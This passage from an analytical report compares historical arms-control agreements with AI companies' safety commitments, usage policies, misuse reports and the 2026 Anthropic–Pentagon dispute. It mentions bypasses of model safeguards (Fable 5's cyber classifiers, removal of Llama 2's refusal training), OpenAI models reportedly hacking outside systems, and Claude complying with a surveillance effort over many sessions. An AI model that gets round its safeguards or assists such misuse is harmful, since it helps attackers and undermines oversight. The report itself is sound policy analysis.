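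That conditional statement is now most of what remains. In March, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich wrote in Bidgood and Revill's study that Russia still seemed to be respecting the limits to some extent. By September, the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, a Russian-led military alliance expressed regret that nobody had put Putin's offer into effect, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

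Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without setting a date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they announced no arms-control talks, and that Putin acknowledged nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. Both countries could load more warheads onto the missiles they already have. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States began to expand its deployed forces. Fear of starting that race gives both countries a reason for restraint, but neither has inspectors to check that the other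 is holding back.

### A pledge about hacking

In September 2015, Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Barack Obama promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. It did not provide for inspectors, but security companies and intelligence agencies could often trace a break-in to a particular group of hackers.

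China had reasons to agree. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking the year before, and American officials had signalled that they were preparing sanctions. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought American pressure and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military had both contributed. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, which China denied.

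Of these agreements, the cyber pledge may be the most like a limit on AI use, because it banned a purpose rather than a tool. A break-in to copy aircraft engine plans looks the same whether the hacker works for an air force or a manufacturer. Investigators can tell the difference only if they find out who received the plans. A ban on using an AI model for domestic surveillance has the same difficulty, because analysts can search the same records for permitted or forbidden reasons.

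### What the promises that held had in common

The table applies the three tests for a promise to these cases.

| Promise | Would others see a breach in time? | Would a breach cost more than it gained? | Could a party drop it alone? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use yes, preparations no | Only against an enemy with gas | No exit clause, but many reserved a right to retaliate | Italy broke it in Ethiopia; European armies mostly held back |
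| Test moratorium, 1958 | Not small underground tests | Not for the Soviet Union by 1961 | Yes, at any time | Held for nearly three years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Soviet leaders thought not | Yes, with three months' notice | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Mostly no | Probably, as there was little to gain | Yes, without notice | Largely carried out |
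| Kellogg–Briand Pact, 1928 | Yes | Not in the short run | No exit clause, but each judged its own self-defence | Japan broke it in 1931 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Mostly yes | Yes, until Japan's aims changed | Yes, with two years' notice | Largely held until the end of 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (North Korea) | Partly | North Korea thought not | Yes, with three months' notice | North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
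| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Yes | Russia thought not | No exit clause, but Russia reinterpreted it | Russia broke it in 2014 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, while inspections lasted | Yes at first, less so later | Yes, with six months' notice | The missiles went; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2011 | Yes, until 2020 | Apparently yes | Yes, with three months' notice | Expired in 2026 |
| US–China cyber pledge, 2015 | Often late, and the motive was unclear | While sanctions threatened | Yes, at any time | Thefts fell, then US officials alleged breaches |

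Whether others could see a breach is a poor guide to which agreements succeeded. Most of the 1991 nuclear cuts held even though nobody could verify them, while the whole world could see Japan's invasion of Manchuria and the agreements against it still failed. The freedom to leave is also a poor guide because nearly every party had it, although a long notice period gave the others time to react.

What a party stood to gain by breaking its promise explains more. Some promises held because the weapon was worth little or had become a danger to its owner. Others held because an equally strong enemy could retaliate with the same weapon, as with gas in Europe, or because each side was giving up something similar and cheating would end the other's restraint. Promises failed when a party came to put a higher value on what they forbade, as Japan did with battleships. This explanation is somewhat circular,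 because historians judge how much a government wanted something partly by what it did to get it.

A contract that limits military AI starts with few of these advantages. Armed forces want the technology, and it is becoming more useful every year. If they break the contract, the supplier has no comparable way to retaliate except by withdrawing access to the model.

Well-known cases are unrepresentative, because people remember triumphs and betrayals. Few people remember the nuclear test moratorium that Gorbachev declared in 1985, which the United States did not join. American officials saw it as a publicity stunt, partly because Gorbachev announced it on television a day after telling President Reagan. Bidgood and Revill think it still helped to revive talks on limiting tests. People also forget dull successes, such as the 1817 agreement that limited British and American warships on the Great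 Lakes. Bidgood and Revill warn that their own three cases, all American or Soviet, are too few to generalise from with much confidence.

An arms-control agreement looks successful if nobody discovers the violations. If the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik had not defected and revealed his country's secret biological weapons program, historians might still be citing the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that great powers keep promises no one can check.

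## How AI companies have kept their public commitments

Historians learned about the Soviet germ programme from defectors, but anyone checking whether AI companies keep their promises has had only a few leaks and must rely mostly on what the companies publish. On that evidence, companies have done much of what they promised when it was easy, and several have rewritten promises that became hard to keep.

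### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have testers attack their models to find dangers, to protect the models' weights from theft, and to label images and audio made by AI.

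In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence for a yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

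The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%, most of the others got between 37% and 53%, and Apple, which signed last, got 13%.

The companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. Half of them make no image or audio models and got the points automatically, but the other half still averaged 84%. The companies overall did much worse on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and worst on protecting model weights (17%), where eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them.

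A zero in this audit means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but say little about how, because describing the defences could help a thief. The scoring can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

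The audit therefore measures disclosure, which can differ a lot from conduct. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's high score can still be right, but nobody could have learned of those warnings from the company's published documents.

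The audit also can't show whether signing changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, the same selection problem researchers face with treaties. They blame much of the uncertainty on the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor what companies did or to tell the public about it. They suggest that companies publish a report of what they changed six months after signing.

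On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration obtained new promises from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 promises, but it reports to a committee of the company's own board. The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

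### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise that outsiders could check more easily. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

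Twenty companies eventually signed. Publishing a framework was the easiest part of what they promised, but by November 2025 eight of the twenty had still not done it, including all three Chinese companies that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists among the signatories.

But the Seoul promise probably did change some companies' behaviour. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and more than half of those came out in 2025, the year of the deadline. (Laws that now require frameworks gave companies another reason.)

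Most frameworks contain what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has reached a given level of dangerous ability. Such a promise can restrain a company only if outsiders can tell when the condition has been met and what precautions the company must then take.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades of practice, but a company that matched its highest-scoring rival on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

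The frameworks were weakest in the parts that would restrict what a company could do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Like Wang's team, they judged documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework requires.

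The newest grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute asks outside experts to grade the companies. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− to F. On existential safety, which concerns preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, none of the nine companies got more than a D+ and six got an F. Overall, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

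The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Three promises that companies rewrote

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned any use with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January, OpenAI dropped the mention of the military and replaced the ban with a rule against using its service to harm yourself or others, including to "develop or use weapons". OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with a Pentagon research agency, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether it allowed such work.

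Both reasons may be true. A blanket ban on military use would block even uses that few people fear, such as an army summarising its medical records with a chatbot. But the rewrite also opened the military market to OpenAI, which won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. OpenAI had described the new policy only as clearer, and it was a reporter comparing the two versions who revealed that the military ban was gone.

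In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. That June, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with international law and human rights. Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security.

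Anthropic gave up the most ambitious of the three promises. The 2023 and 2024 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list includes the strictest safeguards, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

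Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing the promise is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while careless rivals went ahead, it argued, the rivals would set the pace and the cautious developer could no longer do useful safety research. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that with AI advancing so fast, the company didn't feel it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before it was tested.

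Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy did not require it. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to approve the outsiders who review its risk reports. In May it redefined the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In July it changed its promise to show unredacted risk reports to nearly all staff, promising instead to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's page on the policy, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists the July version, 3.4, as current.

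### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise with three promises that depend on what its rivals do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a big lead |
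| There is strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival with a similar model has weak safeguards | Nothing about delay, except that it would strongly consider a pause |

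The last row describes the race that most worries people, and in that case Anthropic has promised only to consider stopping. The second row may apply less often than it seems, because it requires strong evidence about every rival. If there are four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of showing that its safeguards are good enough, there is only a 41% chance that all four will do so.

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its own framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards in place until it has evidence that a rival has released such a system, whereas Anthropic has a duty to delay only once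 it has evidence that a rival has good safeguards or that Anthropic itself is ahead. This makes OpenAI's wording stricter when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

Supporters of such clauses think they are honest. An unconditional promise to stop would be hard to believe if stopping alone would ruin the company, they argue, but a company might keep a promise to stop when the others do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI similarly concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments on paper that the company won't follow.

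Critics answer that people wanted the promise precisely for the case in which rivals were careless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. A reader replying to the defence of the new policy on the forum LessWrong quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments, which said that a company would delay "if needed". The reader found it odd to suppose that this had included the unstated condition "unless other groups are not also delaying".

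The old policy included the warning, but few people reading its main promise would have guessed how important the warning was. Anyone who accepted lower pay to join Anthropic because of that promise has some reason to feel misled, even if the new version is a better guide to what the company will do.

Conditional promises can work between rivals who can see what each other is doing, as the pause in nuclear testing did from 1958 to 1961. But an AI company can't easily see how carefully a rival guards its unreleased models, and a company that wants to go ahead will find it easy to believe that its rivals are careless.

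Some frameworks go further and measure a model's risk against what competitors already offer, on the reasoning that a model adds little danger if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if each company allowed itself to release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one on sale, the accepted risk would nearly double after seven releases. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that such comparisons could let standards slip across the industry over time. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

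### Promises that companies kept at a cost

In October 2018, four months after publishing its AI principles, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

Anthropic kept an if-then commitment in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, so it launched the model with the stricter protections that its policy required. These included classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers. Classifiers cost money to run, and in Anthropic's earlier research a set of them added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. But eight days before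 the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the required security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, according to the changelog in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. That may well be right, but the change also made the commitment easier to meet just before it took effect.

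The same week Anthropic dropped its promise about unilateral safeguards, it refused to give up its two limits on military use, even though the Pentagon was threatening to blacklist it. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* took the refusal as a sign that the company's commitments were more than rhetoric. It also reported that xAI had just agreed to let the Pentagon use its model in classified systems without restrictions.

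Companies have started to carry out some of their newer promises too. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same first step, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic also publicly set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

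*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This may be the costliest recent step by an AI company, and no clause clearly required it. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up its promise to hold back regardless of its rivals. Pausing general release is a much smaller step than pausing development, and Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes.

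Amodei suggests that such sacrifices can help a company recruit. When someone turns down a rival to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell the rival which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says the rival soon takes more interest in that practice. Amodei is a chief executive praising his own strategy, but his account fits the history of Google's pledge, which began with a staff revolt.

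### Changing a promise without anyone's consent

Each of the three companies changed the text of its promise, as it was entitled to do, rather than break it in the ordinary sense. An auditor who checks companies against their current policies would therefore find no violation. A high compliance rate would be even less informative about AI companies than about states, which usually can't rewrite a treaty alone.

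A company can change what a promise requires without editing the promise itself, by redefining the terms it depends on. Anthropic's duties to delay apply only to highly capable models, and it has revised the definition of such a model twice since February. In July it decided that a model would not qualify just because AI was speeding up research, if overall progress was not accelerating. Anthropic says the threshold has proved difficult to define. It publishes each change with an explanation, so outsiders can follow its revisions much more easily than OpenAI's in 2024, but they have no power to stop a change.

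The companies dropped promises for much the same reason states have. Google and Anthropic both pointed to competition, and OpenAI pointed to useful work that its rule seemed to forbid. In each case, what the company had renounced had become more valuable. Promises to publish documents and run tests have lasted better, partly because companies give up less to keep them. The sample is small, and reporters are more likely to write about a deleted pledge than one left in place.

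Companies also seem to face a modest penalty for rewriting a promise. Five months after Anthropic's change, the AI Safety Index criticised it but still ranked the company first, because its competitors looked worse. Employees and customers who dislike a revision have the same competitors to choose from.

Unlike Japan when it left the Washington Naval Treaty, Anthropic doesn't have to give notice before loosening its policy. It promises only to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. Its board must approve the change and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust has no veto. Anthropic could give the trust a veto, as it already has over the choice of outside reviewers. It could also announce any loosening several months ahead, to give employees, customers and legislators time to object.

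## Usage policies and licences applied to ordinary users

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company also promises to follow its usage policy, usually by accepting terms that few people read. Most users give up nothing by promising not to build a weapon with the model, because they never wanted to. Someone planning mass murder won't worry about breaching a contract. The company's main penalty is to close the account, and a user it knows only by an email address can open another. In the inequality for self-enforcing agreements, *L* is close to zero for such a person, so even certain detection wouldn't deter them. The policy can protect people from such a user only if the company notices the forbidden use and stops it in time.

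### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from making or planning to use "biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons", and from altering biological or chemical agents "to adjust or optimize their lethality". It also bans "malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page, which tracks changes to it. The shorter list in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* includes "weapons development" and "destruction of property or systems".

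These clauses are useful even if nobody breaks them, because they tell an honest business what it may build. They also let the company close an account without proving a crime. But they don't require the company to act. Anthropic writes only that it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access".

The wording of the rules rarely settles whether a particular user has broken them, because work on a vaccine can look much like work on a weapon. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way".

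### A few dangerous people among a billion users

Companies enforce their policies with a safety stack, the technical controls around a model. They train the model to refuse some requests, use classifiers to block others, and monitor accounts so investigators can look into suspicious ones.

When almost all users are harmless, even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a company has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious harm, and its classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag 990 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. The company can't close a million accounts to stop 990 people, or properly investigate a million people.

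A company can reduce false alarms by loosening the classifier, but it will then miss more real misuse. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tightened Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards after researchers at Amazon found a way around them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the added classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming. A month later, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards, making the large cut in blocks that Constantin reported.

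A company that cannot identify its users may have to cut off all of them to comply with a rule that bars only some. The Amazon findings led the US government to impose export controls in June that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The government lifted the controls after 19 days.

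### What the companies have caught

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they find. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. The next month, Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it and closing accounts. The hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them.

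*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to classify. In 69% of them, the user had developed tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used Claude to move around inside a network after breaking in. Many of the bans may therefore have come while attackers were still preparing, when a ban could prevent some harm, although it wouldn't delete malware that Claude had already written.

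Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the most detailed cases, covering activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic caught some of it early. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that in June the company banned an account that was building a commercial system to spy on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, before the system was working.

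Other misuse lasted longer. One group of criminals used a stolen API key, a code that gives software access to the model, for about three weeks. A team of Russian freelancers began using Claude in mid-May to build a swarm of attack drones, and Anthropic took up to three and a half months to stop them. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval.

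In northern Yemen, a team used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests. The team test-fired a rocket, and when the test apparently failed, they asked Claude why within hours.

Anthropic closed the accounts it could link to each of these operations, shared information with governments and other companies in many cases, and adjusted its safeguards. For example, it closed 16 accounts belonging to two units linked to Iranian security agencies. But a ban can't undo the help a user has already received. The Yemeni team had built a simulation toolkit that works offline. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so the ban disrupted the consultant's development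 work but not the surveillance.

The report also describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm. In one case, researchers with a state-backed grant wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to spread more easily or evade immune defences. Claude refused the most sensitive requests, so the reseller the researchers were using sent them to a rival model with weaker safeguards. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, called this a reminder that "one lab's safety rules only go so far".

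In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu, but the safeguards partly worked, because classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the country was relying on AI companies to stop biological weapons voluntarily, according to Common Dreams.

Misuse reports count only what a company found and chose to publish, so a rise in the figures may reflect more misuse or better detection. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned users posing a medium or higher risk rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year they studied, and they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. Companies also have a commercial interest in looking vigilant, though Anthropic reports failures too, including a surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

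Only one of the cases in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, and that was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Strong safeguards may have kept misusers away from these models, but misusers may also have chosen easier targets or escaped notice. The models had also been public for only part of the period.

A company could have its own testers pose as misusers to estimate how many real ones it misses. If investigators caught 40 out of 100 testers, 1,000 bans of real misusers would suggest about 2,500 real misusers in all. The estimate would be too low if real misusers hid better than the testers.

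### Vetting users before giving them more

Andrew Weber, who oversaw defences against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons at the Pentagon under President Obama, called in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* for companies to limit AI tools capable of advanced biological research to trusted researchers.

Anthropic already does something like this with the model it released in November 2026, reserving the Mythos 5.2 version for approved applicants and giving everyone else Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets three levels of access for security work. (Biomedical researchers apply through a separate programme, and governments can negotiate their own terms.)

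| Level | Who can apply | What Anthropic allows | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, such as analysing malware | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks that test critical systems, such as power grids | 25 |

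Applicants must prove who they are, and organisations seeking Red Team Access must also show evidence of their security work. The usage policy still applies to them in full. Anthropic normally keeps a record of their activity and can withdraw access if it sees a violation.

This makes the user's promise much more credible. A security firm that abuses Mythos can't open another account under a new email address, and it might lose clients if it loses access. So *p*, the chance of detection, and *L* are higher than for an anonymous user. The firm also has a name and an address, so its victims can sue it and the police can find it.

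A rogue employee or a thief could still misuse a vetted organisation's access. Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they have security measures such as background checks. It also lets some customers use the models without data retention, which would leave investigators with less evidence. Anthropic requires organisations that still use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, which should help because a thief could use a single stolen key for a week at most, instead of three.

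### Licences for models that anyone can download

The maker of an open-weight model can't see what people ask their own copies or cut off their access. The model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training, but in 2023 researchers undid this training in a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Meta publishes Llama under a licence that requires users to follow its acceptable use policy. The policy forbids uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build a military tool called ChatBIT. They had trained the model further on 100,000 records of military dialogue and wanted the tool to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Reuters couldn't confirm how well it worked,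 and nobody has shown that the army used it in the field.

Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and against its policy, and that a single outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in AI. That may be true, but Meta could have done little anyway. Under its usual Llama licence, Meta can end a violator's permission to use the model, the violator must then delete their copy, and California courts hear any disputes. A judge there has no practical way to make a Chinese military academy delete a file. Meta could refuse to release future models, but the researchers would still have the old one.

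Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security work. Until then, its ban had probably restrained the Chinese army less than American defence companies, which Meta could easily have sued. Some developers don't try to restrict military use. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which doesn't limit what people use the model for.

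Many people value open-weight models because the maker can't interfere. A hospital that runs one on its own computers can keep patient records private, and no company can suddenly withdraw the model. But the same independence protected the surveillance system in Mali from Anthropic's ban.

A closed model's safeguards protect the public less when people can soon download an equally capable model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

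GPT-6 Astra, one of the two OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, was already available in September 2026. Open-weight models may take longer than usual to match such a large jump. If they don't, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking abilities by about spring 2027, and no company will be able to cut off their access by closing an account.

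## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon can do far more to retaliate against Anthropic than an ordinary user whose account the company closes. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use. When the company refused, President Trump and the Pentagon tried to exclude it from all government work.

### From a security clearance to a demand

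American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for more than a year Anthropic's limits caused little friction. Much of the public evidence comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly agreed on. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon cleared it to work on top-secret projects. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

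The Pentagon used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public version. It could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and to conduct offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract imposed these two limits. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

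In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, extended the demand to every supplier. In a section of an AI strategy memo headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services.

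Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model might remove. He objected to surveillance because AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of almost everyone. A clause that permits any lawful use wouldn't prevent this if the law doesn't prohibit it.

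The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier write the rules. That worry is reasonable if the rules are vague, because officers would have to guess how a company would interpret them. But if the Pentagon really had no interest in either use, the limits would have made little difference at the time and would mainly have kept it from changing its mind later.

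### The Maduro operation

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports said that Anthropic later raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor that uses Claude in its products, about the model's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, took this as a warning. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal, quotes him as writing that it raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

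Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Lin found nothing in the government's evidence to show whether the executive who asked was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and he wrote that the existing contract clearly allowed it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to the use.

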